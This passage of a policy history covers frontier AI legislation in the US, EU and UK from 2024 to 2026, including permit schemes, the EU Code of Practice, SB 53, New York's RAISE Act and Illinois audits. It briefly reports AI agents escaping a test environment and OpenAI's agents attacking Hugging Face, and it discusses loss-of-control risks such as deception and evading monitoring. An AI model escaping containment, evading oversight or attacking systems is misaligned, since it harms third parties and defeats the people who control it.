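### Permits and emergency powers

Researchers and campaigners had been writing more ambitious proposals for Congress. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a consultancy, published an action plan commissioned by the State Department. It recommended emergency safeguards, followed by permanent rules and a new regulator. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, presented its own draft law as the counterpart to the plan's legislative part. The group announced the full text on 9 April in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*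 (2024).

The draft would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sorted AI systems into tiers. thezvi went through it section by section in *RTFB*. Systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would start in the lowest tier, with no restrictions. Training with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of SB 1047's compute threshold, would cost about $1 million at the chip price worked out above. Developers of medium-concern systems, which began at 10^24 FLOP, would have to register their training plans, test each system every month, and stop training if it scored 80 percent on any of the chosen tests of dangerous ability.

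A system that reached that point would be classed as high-concern, and its developer would need separate permits for the hardware, for training, for holding the weights and for deployment. A substantial change to the model or its users would require a new application. Panels of three randomly chosen officials would decide within 60 days, scoring each plan on questions such as whether the model could escape during training. Applicants could appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Developers of specialised systems, such as weather forecasting models, could use a two-page fast-track form. The agency would also define an extremely high-concern tier within a year, and for systems in that tier it would consider whether the developer had mathematical proof of safety.

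In an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt all frontier AI development. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, a reply to a critic, that these powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. The president could extend them to a year, and a longer extension would need congressional approval. Anyone who knowingly trained a system after the agency had refused a permit could face 10 to 25 years in prison.

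Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the plan an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is the legal term for requiring government permission before speech. thezvi supported most of the plan's aims but shared some of the critics' worries. Because the agency could weigh an applicant's reputation, he thought a company might follow every rule and still lose its permit if officials disliked it. He also thought that a developer who published a high-concern model's weights could not meet most of the deployment criteria, since anyone could remove the safeguards and nobody could shut down the copies. The draft told officials to weigh the benefits of open release, but he did not see how an honest reviewer could approve one.

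The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the text. No member of Congress introduced it. By July the group, citing an election year and a short congressional calendar, was asking for cybersecurity standards, emergency planning and whistleblower protection (*CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*, 2024).

In April 2024 a bipartisan group of senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a framework for federal oversight of extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks from AI. They left open whether a new agency should do this work. Romney later turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created a new office in the Commerce Department. Its opening provisions called for addressing extreme risks while keeping America's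 lead and leaving the market open to new firms. It was introduced on 19 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended and Romney retired, so it had almost no chance of a hearing.

### Whether the field neglected advocacy

In 2025 Green-Lowe argued that people worried about AI had funded too much research and too little political advocacy. He estimated that the field had at least three researchers for every advocate. As a result, he thought, good ideas stayed in papers, and nobody drafted them as legislation or took them to officials. He called such ideas "orphaned" and listed eleven, including mandatory insurance for AI developers and a crisis hotline between governments.

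Part of his explanation was that congressional staff are busy and would sooner take up a finished bill than work out the details of a general idea. Drafting a bill also forces people to make choices they can avoid in a paper. When his group wrote its bill, congressional offices kept asking which department should run the new regulator. The drafters learned from NIST that it did not want to enforce AI safety rules, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office, which Romney's bill also proposed.

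SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with this argument if the argument is meant to explain why such laws fail. The bill had a committed author, a detailed text, three organisations working for it and large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it. More drafting would not obviously have changed his mind, though a larger campaign might have. The Center for AI Policy drafted its own bill but found no sponsor for it. That bill included permits and prison terms, so legislators would have had to support much stronger measures than those in SB 1047. Green-Lowe could fairly reply that one small group's results don't show what a well-funded effort could do, especially against an industry with much more to spend on lobbying.

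It can also be reasonable to have many more ideas than bills, because some policies that look promising turn out to be unworkable or harmful, and it is better to discover this before they become law. The ratio of researchers to advocates therefore doesn't show by itself that the field got the balance wrong.

Green-Lowe's advice better explains how a proposal can survive defeat. After the veto, Wiener still had a text, allies and a detailed record of what his opponents would not accept. He used them to write the narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto.

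## Europe and Britain, 2023 to 2026

The EU and Britain dealt with many of the same companies and experts as the United States, but they had no 60-vote Senate rule and no quarrel over state laws, two of the conditions often used to explain why American frontier bills failed. The EU enacted binding rules in 2024. The British government promised a law that year but had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

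### How frontier models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. The proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. It banned a few uses, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and placed few or no duties on most others. A model like GPT-4, which can screen applicants or write poems, did not fit this scheme. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the bill still needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

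In June 2023 the Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead that November. According to CSIS, member states had been reluctant from the outset to put obligations on frontier developers. The negotiators compromised in December on two tiers. Developers of all general-purpose models, which in practice means those trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Models with "systemic risk" carry four further duties:

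- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. A model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. CSIS reports that the negotiators used President Biden's 2023 order, which set a threshold of 10^26, as a benchmark.

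A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Crossing the threshold therefore shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In California, by contrast, a model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model regardless of any evidence its developer offers.

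### The Code of Practice

The Act covers the four duties in only a few lines and leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office drafted the code, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who had backed California's SB 1047, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

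The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the upper tier. It names four risks that every developer must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large numbers of people; and loss of control. The chapter describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible sources it lists include deception, self-replication, and models that create or improve other AI systems.

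A developer that signs the Code must write a safety framework stating in advance what level of each risk it would accept. It tests each model against those levels, reports the results to the AI Office, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. This resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. Under the Code, however, the developer sets its own limits, so a company that tolerates more risk has an easier test to pass, although the AI Office can challenge its judgement.

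Outside evaluation was the most disputed part. Industry said it went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text requires outside evaluators but, as CSIS explains, exempts developers whose models are similar to one already considered safe enough, or who cannot find qualified experts. The second exemption could matter a good deal while such experts remain scarce.

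Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must show the AI Office in another way that it meets them.

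### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect and days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation (Soares, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

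The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing, and can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses. This is a form of the blocking authority that sponsors of several American bills were still seeking in December 2026. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to go to court for such an order.

The European Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a recall under these rules by early December 2026. Before the powers took effect, it described technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and said it might use the formal powers where talks were not enough. Talks may well work, since most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the talks have led a company to change anything. The AI Office may also be too small for its job. Lawfare's *How Much Power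 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed other parts of the Act. It moved the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The systemic-risk duties stayed in place, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them on schedule.

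The rules for frontier models were a late addition to the Act, but they came into force before most of the rules for particular uses, which were its original focus. One reason was that the high-risk rules depended on technical standards that were not ready, while frontier developers already had the Code. Rules based on how people use AI, which Governor Newsom had preferred, have so far been harder to put into practice in the EU than rules for frontier models.

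### Britain's missing bill

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and founded the first government institute for testing frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, and won a large majority that July.

The new government was more tentative in its first King's Speech, which set out its plans for new laws. It said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Deniston, Edwards and Bond reported in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. A draft bill expected by the end of 2024 did not appear. Some 20 months after the speech, there had still been no public consultation, according to *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion article in Computer Weekly.

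The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, did not include an AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). The government chose to put AI measures into bills on other subjects, according to DLA Piper's *UK the King’s Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026). One of these would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled environments. Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, has not revived the promised bill.

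By December 2025 the campaign group ControlAI had recruited more than 100 MPs and peers to back its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. It then sought support for a ban. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

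Seventy is about one in twenty members of the two houses, which is a lot for a proposal to outlaw a technology that does not yet exist, but far too few to pass a bill against the government's wishes. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills seldom succeed unless the government gives them time, and the government said this one was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the main debate for 13 November, and the bill had not become law by early December.

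### The reasons ministers gave

The government emphasised economic growth when it discussed AI. In a Commons debate in December 2025, excerpted in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that science, technology and AI would lead the country's prosperity, and described new zones for AI investment. A government trying to attract AI companies has a reason to avoid giving them new duties, but Narayan was answering a question about growth and did not offer this as an argument against a bill.

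In April 2026, Narayan told an MP that he also wanted the rules for most AI to depend on how people use it (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is close to Newsom's argument, but it leaves room for the exception Labour's manifesto had promised for the most powerful models.

That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself reported that AI agents had acted outside their operators' intentions, in one case by breaking out of an isolated test environment. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that existing security measures, combined with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He announced £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. If he was right about the security measures, skilled organisations had failed to take known precautions,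 and a legal duty is one way to make them do so. Narayan also said that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards, which suggests that better defences for potential victims would not be enough.

At Labour's conference, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that the minister was overstating the law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) explains that developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and that they face a possible lawsuit from the owners, not a ban, if they copy other material without permission.

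Even if Narayan had been right about copyright, his argument covered only models trained in Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim over training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. People in Britain can still use or misuse a model built abroad.

Ministers' better argument was that Britain cannot do much alone. Most advanced models come from American and Chinese companies, and Narayan told Parliament that no country could deal with the risks by itself. The EU regulates foreign developers by setting conditions for selling in its market. Britain could do the same, but its market is much smaller, so a developer would lose less by staying out.

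### Pressure for a bill in November 2026

On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour majority, found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps. The EU already has rules or powers that address at least four of them: access to models, incident reporting, the power to halt a release, and protection for whistleblowers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on companies' cooperation because it cannot require access to a model before release or make a company act when they disagree about whether a model is safe.

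On 30 November AISI warned in a published letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). It believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it. Burnham responded by proposing an international agreement and a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also mentions another £500 million for testing frontier AI and defences against attack, but no frontier bill. The next day Khan objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that "Principles are not laws".

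### Why the EU legislated and Britain did not

The British government did not act on its promise, even though its large majority let it pass almost any bill it wanted and it had no 60-vote rule to overcome or state AI laws to override. Those obstacles may well matter in Washington, but removing them would not guarantee a law.

Britain also had expert advice. A parliamentary committee called AISI's expertise world-leading, and Bengio chaired the international scientific report on AI safety that grew out of the Bletchley summit. CSIS describes overlapping groups of academics, campaigners and companies working on the European and American rules. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, helped lead the Code's work on transparency and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after his veto. This counts against the idea that frontier laws fail mainly because legislators have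 no one to explain the problem or suggest solutions.

The clearest difference between the EU and Britain is that the EU already had a bill. Its negotiators had spent more than two years on the AI Act when they turned to frontier models, and they had to settle their dispute over those models to pass the rest. British ministers would have had to start a new bill, and they could postpone it without losing anything else they wanted. But having a bill to amend is not enough. In November 2026 the British government was taking a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through Parliament and planned an amendment on the security of its own services, but it announced no amendment on frontier developers. The European Parliament, by contrast, had wanted the frontier rules and had the power to hold out for them.

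Timing also mattered, though two cases are too few to separate its effect from the advantage of having a bill ready. The EU reached its deal in December 2023, when OpenAI was still calling for licences and governments had just met at Bletchley. Labour took office seven months later, and by early 2025 the international summits had turned towards investment and adoption. EU politics shifted in that direction too, but the EU's frontier duties were already law, with set start dates, and stopping them would have required a new vote. British ministers could avoid legislating by not introducing a bill.

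## Transparency proposals and the state laws that followed, 2025 to 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise California on frontier AI. Their final report of June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the first priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. CSIS notes that the report also proposed having outside experts test models.

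The case for starting with disclosure is that legislators disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 did not rest on evidence, and requiring developers to publish their risk assessments should provide some. But developers still choose the tests and write up the results, so legislators may learn less about companies that do little testing.

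### Anthropic's proposal

The following month, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) offered a similar plan for state, federal or international use. It would cover only the largest developers. Anthropic suggested a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, alongside thresholds for the models.

Each developer would write a safety framework explaining how it assessed and reduced unreasonable risks. These would have to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harm from "misaligned model autonomy", meaning a model that acts on its own in ways its developer did not intend. The developer would publish the framework, with sensitive details removed, and certify its compliance. With each new model it would also publish a system card, which summarises the tests, their results and the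 precautions taken.

Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal. Anthropic expected this to protect whistleblowers as well, because existing laws shield employees who report lawbreaking but may not shield those who reveal that a company has broken a voluntary promise. The protection would not cover someone who thought an honestly described framework was dangerously weak.

Anthropic argued that methods for testing models go out of date within months, so fixed government standards would do more harm than good. It presented disclosure as an interim step while industry, governments and academics agreed on better standards. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic already published similar frameworks, and a law would stop the companies from withdrawing them.

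The plan did not require audits or, as CSIS noted with some surprise, protection of a model's weights from theft. It also left out the liability for weak protocols that Anthropic had proposed in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, so developers would still write their own protocols but have less incentive to make them good.

### California's SB 53

Senator Wiener revised SB 53 to follow the expert report more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The final text also contains most of Anthropic's plan: a published framework, a report with each new model, a ban on false statements and lighter duties for smaller developers.

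The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires the framework to describe how a large developer approaches ten subjects. These include identifying dangerous capabilities, securing unreleased models, and handling the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The law does not prescribe the approach. The framework must cover the use of outside assessors, but the developer does not have to hire any. A developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

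SB 53 goes beyond Anthropic's plan in several places. Besides reporting incidents, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These confidential summaries give officials some information about models that the public has not seen. SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents.

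Earlier versions were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They removed or weakened:

- independent audits, which would have begun in 2030
- the maximum penalty, which fell from $10 million to $1 million
- the revenue threshold for the full duties, which rose from $100 million to $500 million
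- the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers
- protection for contractors who report dangers
- public disclosure of risk assessments for models in internal use

The new revenue threshold was about five times the one suggested by Anthropic, a company the law would regulate, so it exempted more companies than Anthropic's figure would have. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. However, the final law broadened the definition of a catastrophe, lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths, the figure in an earlier analysis by the same committee, to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

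The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill after the concessions, according to the September analysis, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted amendments. The analysis notes that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest text.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it protected employees who raised concerns, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

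Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with one taken largely from SB 53, removing the employee protections and the ban on risky releases and cutting the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former size.

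New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still somewhat stricter than California's law. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and consider requiring more information. Before a large developer may build or operate a frontier model in New York, it must file a statement naming its major owners and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. Like a licence, this filing is a condition for operating, but the office does not judge whether the model is safe, and the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

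Illinois started from the same template and added audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer cannot make payment depend on the result. It must show the auditor unredacted documents but may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor then assesses the company's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with its transparency duties. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

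The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. Late amendments clarified who could act as an auditor and how developers could protect their secrets, partly in response to Anthropic and Senate Republicans, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments also postponed the law's main duties from 2027 to 2028.

New York had dropped a similar audit requirement under heavy industry pressure, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its version despite fierce lobbying, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. The requirement may have survived partly because these two leading developers stayed out, but a comparison of two states is weak evidence for this.

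| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training FLOP | Same | Same |
| Annual revenue at which full duties apply | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred |
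| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

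A developer that operates in all three states will have to meet the shortest deadline and undergo the Illinois audit. The law firm Crowell & Moring therefore called the result "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Illinois will let developers follow designated federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules require equivalent audits.

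None of the three laws lets an injured person sue a developer for violating it. The New York and Illinois laws preserve existing rights to sue, so victims there would still depend on ordinary law, such as negligence.

### Four measures in common

CSIS compared these laws with SB 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the EU's Code of Practice, Anthropic's plan and the safety commitments that 20 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It found that all nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. Most also require security against theft, and protections for whistleblowers are common.

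The agreement among the nine texts is less impressive than it looks. The four measures overlap, since the purpose of a safety framework is to assess and reduce risks. The texts also influenced one another, so the governments did not reach nine independent conclusions. CSIS itself attributes the similarity to overlap among the people who worked on the texts and to coordination between state legislators.

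CSIS also found that the stricter measures had fared badly. No newer state bill in its comparison kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and New York dropped a ban on releasing models that posed too much risk. CSIS suggests that legislators elsewhere moved towards California's milder version after the state enacted it.

### Compliance and enforcement

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The document covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. It also explains how the company tests its models and protects their weights. Anthropic said much of the framework came from practices it had followed for years. The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go further than the law.

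This arrangement is sensible for a company, because breaking a promise in the compliance framework can lead to a penalty. But it also lets a developer put modest promises in the binding document and ambitious ones elsewhere. The ban on false statements limits this tactic, since it covers misleading claims about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring special precautions to stop such a model from deceiving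 people or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that the precautions applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts indicated it could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

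Disclosure worked here to the extent that outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with its published promise. The dispute also shows that making companies follow rules they wrote themselves may reward vagueness, because vague promises are harder to enforce. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

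As of early December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, however, over an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part in the attack over about two and a half days in July. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

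The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under it. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

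SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. If the attack injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, the main remaining ground for requiring a report would be the law's narrow clause on models that deceive their developer to evade monitoring. Because legislators narrowed the definition of an incident before passing the bill, a law meant partly to warn officials about loss of control could fail to cover a serious example. The state could still have a case if OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which must address the risks of using its models internally.

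### How much the laws changed

The three laws may show real uptake of the safety agenda, or they may enact only its least demanding part, which companies were already carrying out. The text of the laws supports the second reading, since the California and New York legislatures both found that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers. Anthropic likewise described SB 53 as formalising what responsible companies did voluntarily. The clauses that legislators dropped would have demanded more of companies: outside audits in California, a ban on risky releases in New York, and penalties ten times as large in both states.

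Voluntary practice was uneven, however. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A second group, SaferAI, gave the best company only 34 percent for risk management. Requiring every large developer to disclose its practices therefore creates new obligations for the weaker ones. It also prevents a company under pressure from competitors from quietly dropping its framework, though the company can still weaken it openly.

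The view that states enacted only the least demanding parts of the proposals best fits the duty to publish a framework. It fits less well with the confidential summaries of internal risks and the legal duty to report incidents, which give officials information they could not count on before. It fits the Illinois audit worst, because a company that audits itself voluntarily can stop when the results become embarrassing, while Illinois requires it to continue and publish. By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that transparency was not enough. Illinois enacted its audit requirement after California and New York had both dropped theirs, so California's weaker law did not limit what later states could enact.

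## Congress and the fight over state laws, 2025

Congress can override state AI laws, and for much of 2025 the AI debate in Washington was about whether it should. President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules in January, so new duties for AI developers were most likely to come from the states. Companies that disliked regulation had been able to accept inaction by Congress, but once California and New York were writing laws on frontier AI, those companies needed a federal law to stop the states.

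### The moratorium

In mid-May the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29 to 24, along party lines, for a bill that would bar states from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years, the National Law Review reported. The ban was part of Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed 215 to 214 on 22 May. By then the ban exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP.

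Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband subsidies to satisfy the Senate's rule that budget provisions be mainly about money. He rewrote it after the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the Senate version excluded states that regulated AI from a new $500 million fund. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress argued that the wording probably applied to the entire $42.5 billion broadband programme. If so, a state that regulated AI could lose most of its broadband money rather than just a modest grant.

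Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the ban from ten years to five and to exempt child protection laws and a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Critics said that even exempted laws could lose their exemption if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to delete the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1 after four in the morning on 1 July, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

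Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted for deletion after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, and said it would have "passed easily" if she had stayed. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, opposed the budget bill as a whole. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, also thought it failed because of its drafting and the budget rules, not because nearly every senator rejected the idea. But those rules had offered its supporters an unusually easy route, since an ordinary bill would have needed 60 votes, including some from Democrats.

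### Fifty rulebooks or none

Sam Altman, who had asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, told Cruz in May 2025 that he could hardly see how OpenAI would comply with "50 different sets of regulation". Supporters of the moratorium also argued that a patchwork of laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that the federal government would gain $600 billion by 2035 from a ten-year pause, according to S&P Global (2025). That sum consists of cheaper government purchasing and extra tax revenue from an AI boom, not savings on compliance. It therefore depends on how much growth state laws would otherwise prevent, which was very hard to measure when few of those laws had taken effect.

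Opponents replied that the moratorium would remove existing protections and put nothing in their place. It would have blocked at least 200 laws, according to a Public Citizen count cited in Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after using a chatbot, wrote that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats.

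Dario Amodei of Anthropic also objected to the moratorium. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he understood the worry about inconsistent laws but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year freeze without a federal plan would leave nobody able to respond. He proposed a national transparency standard that could supersede the state laws.

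Catastrophic risk played a small part in this fight. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed the kinds of law in danger: rules on deepfakes in election advertising, rent-setting software, algorithmic discrimination, consumer profiling and the copying of performers' voices. It included no frontier safety law, because no state had one yet. California's SB 53 was still a bill, and New York's legislature had only just passed the RAISE Act. A ban on enforcing laws about AI models would have covered both, but the people who defeated it were mostly defending other kinds of state law.

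### The defence bill

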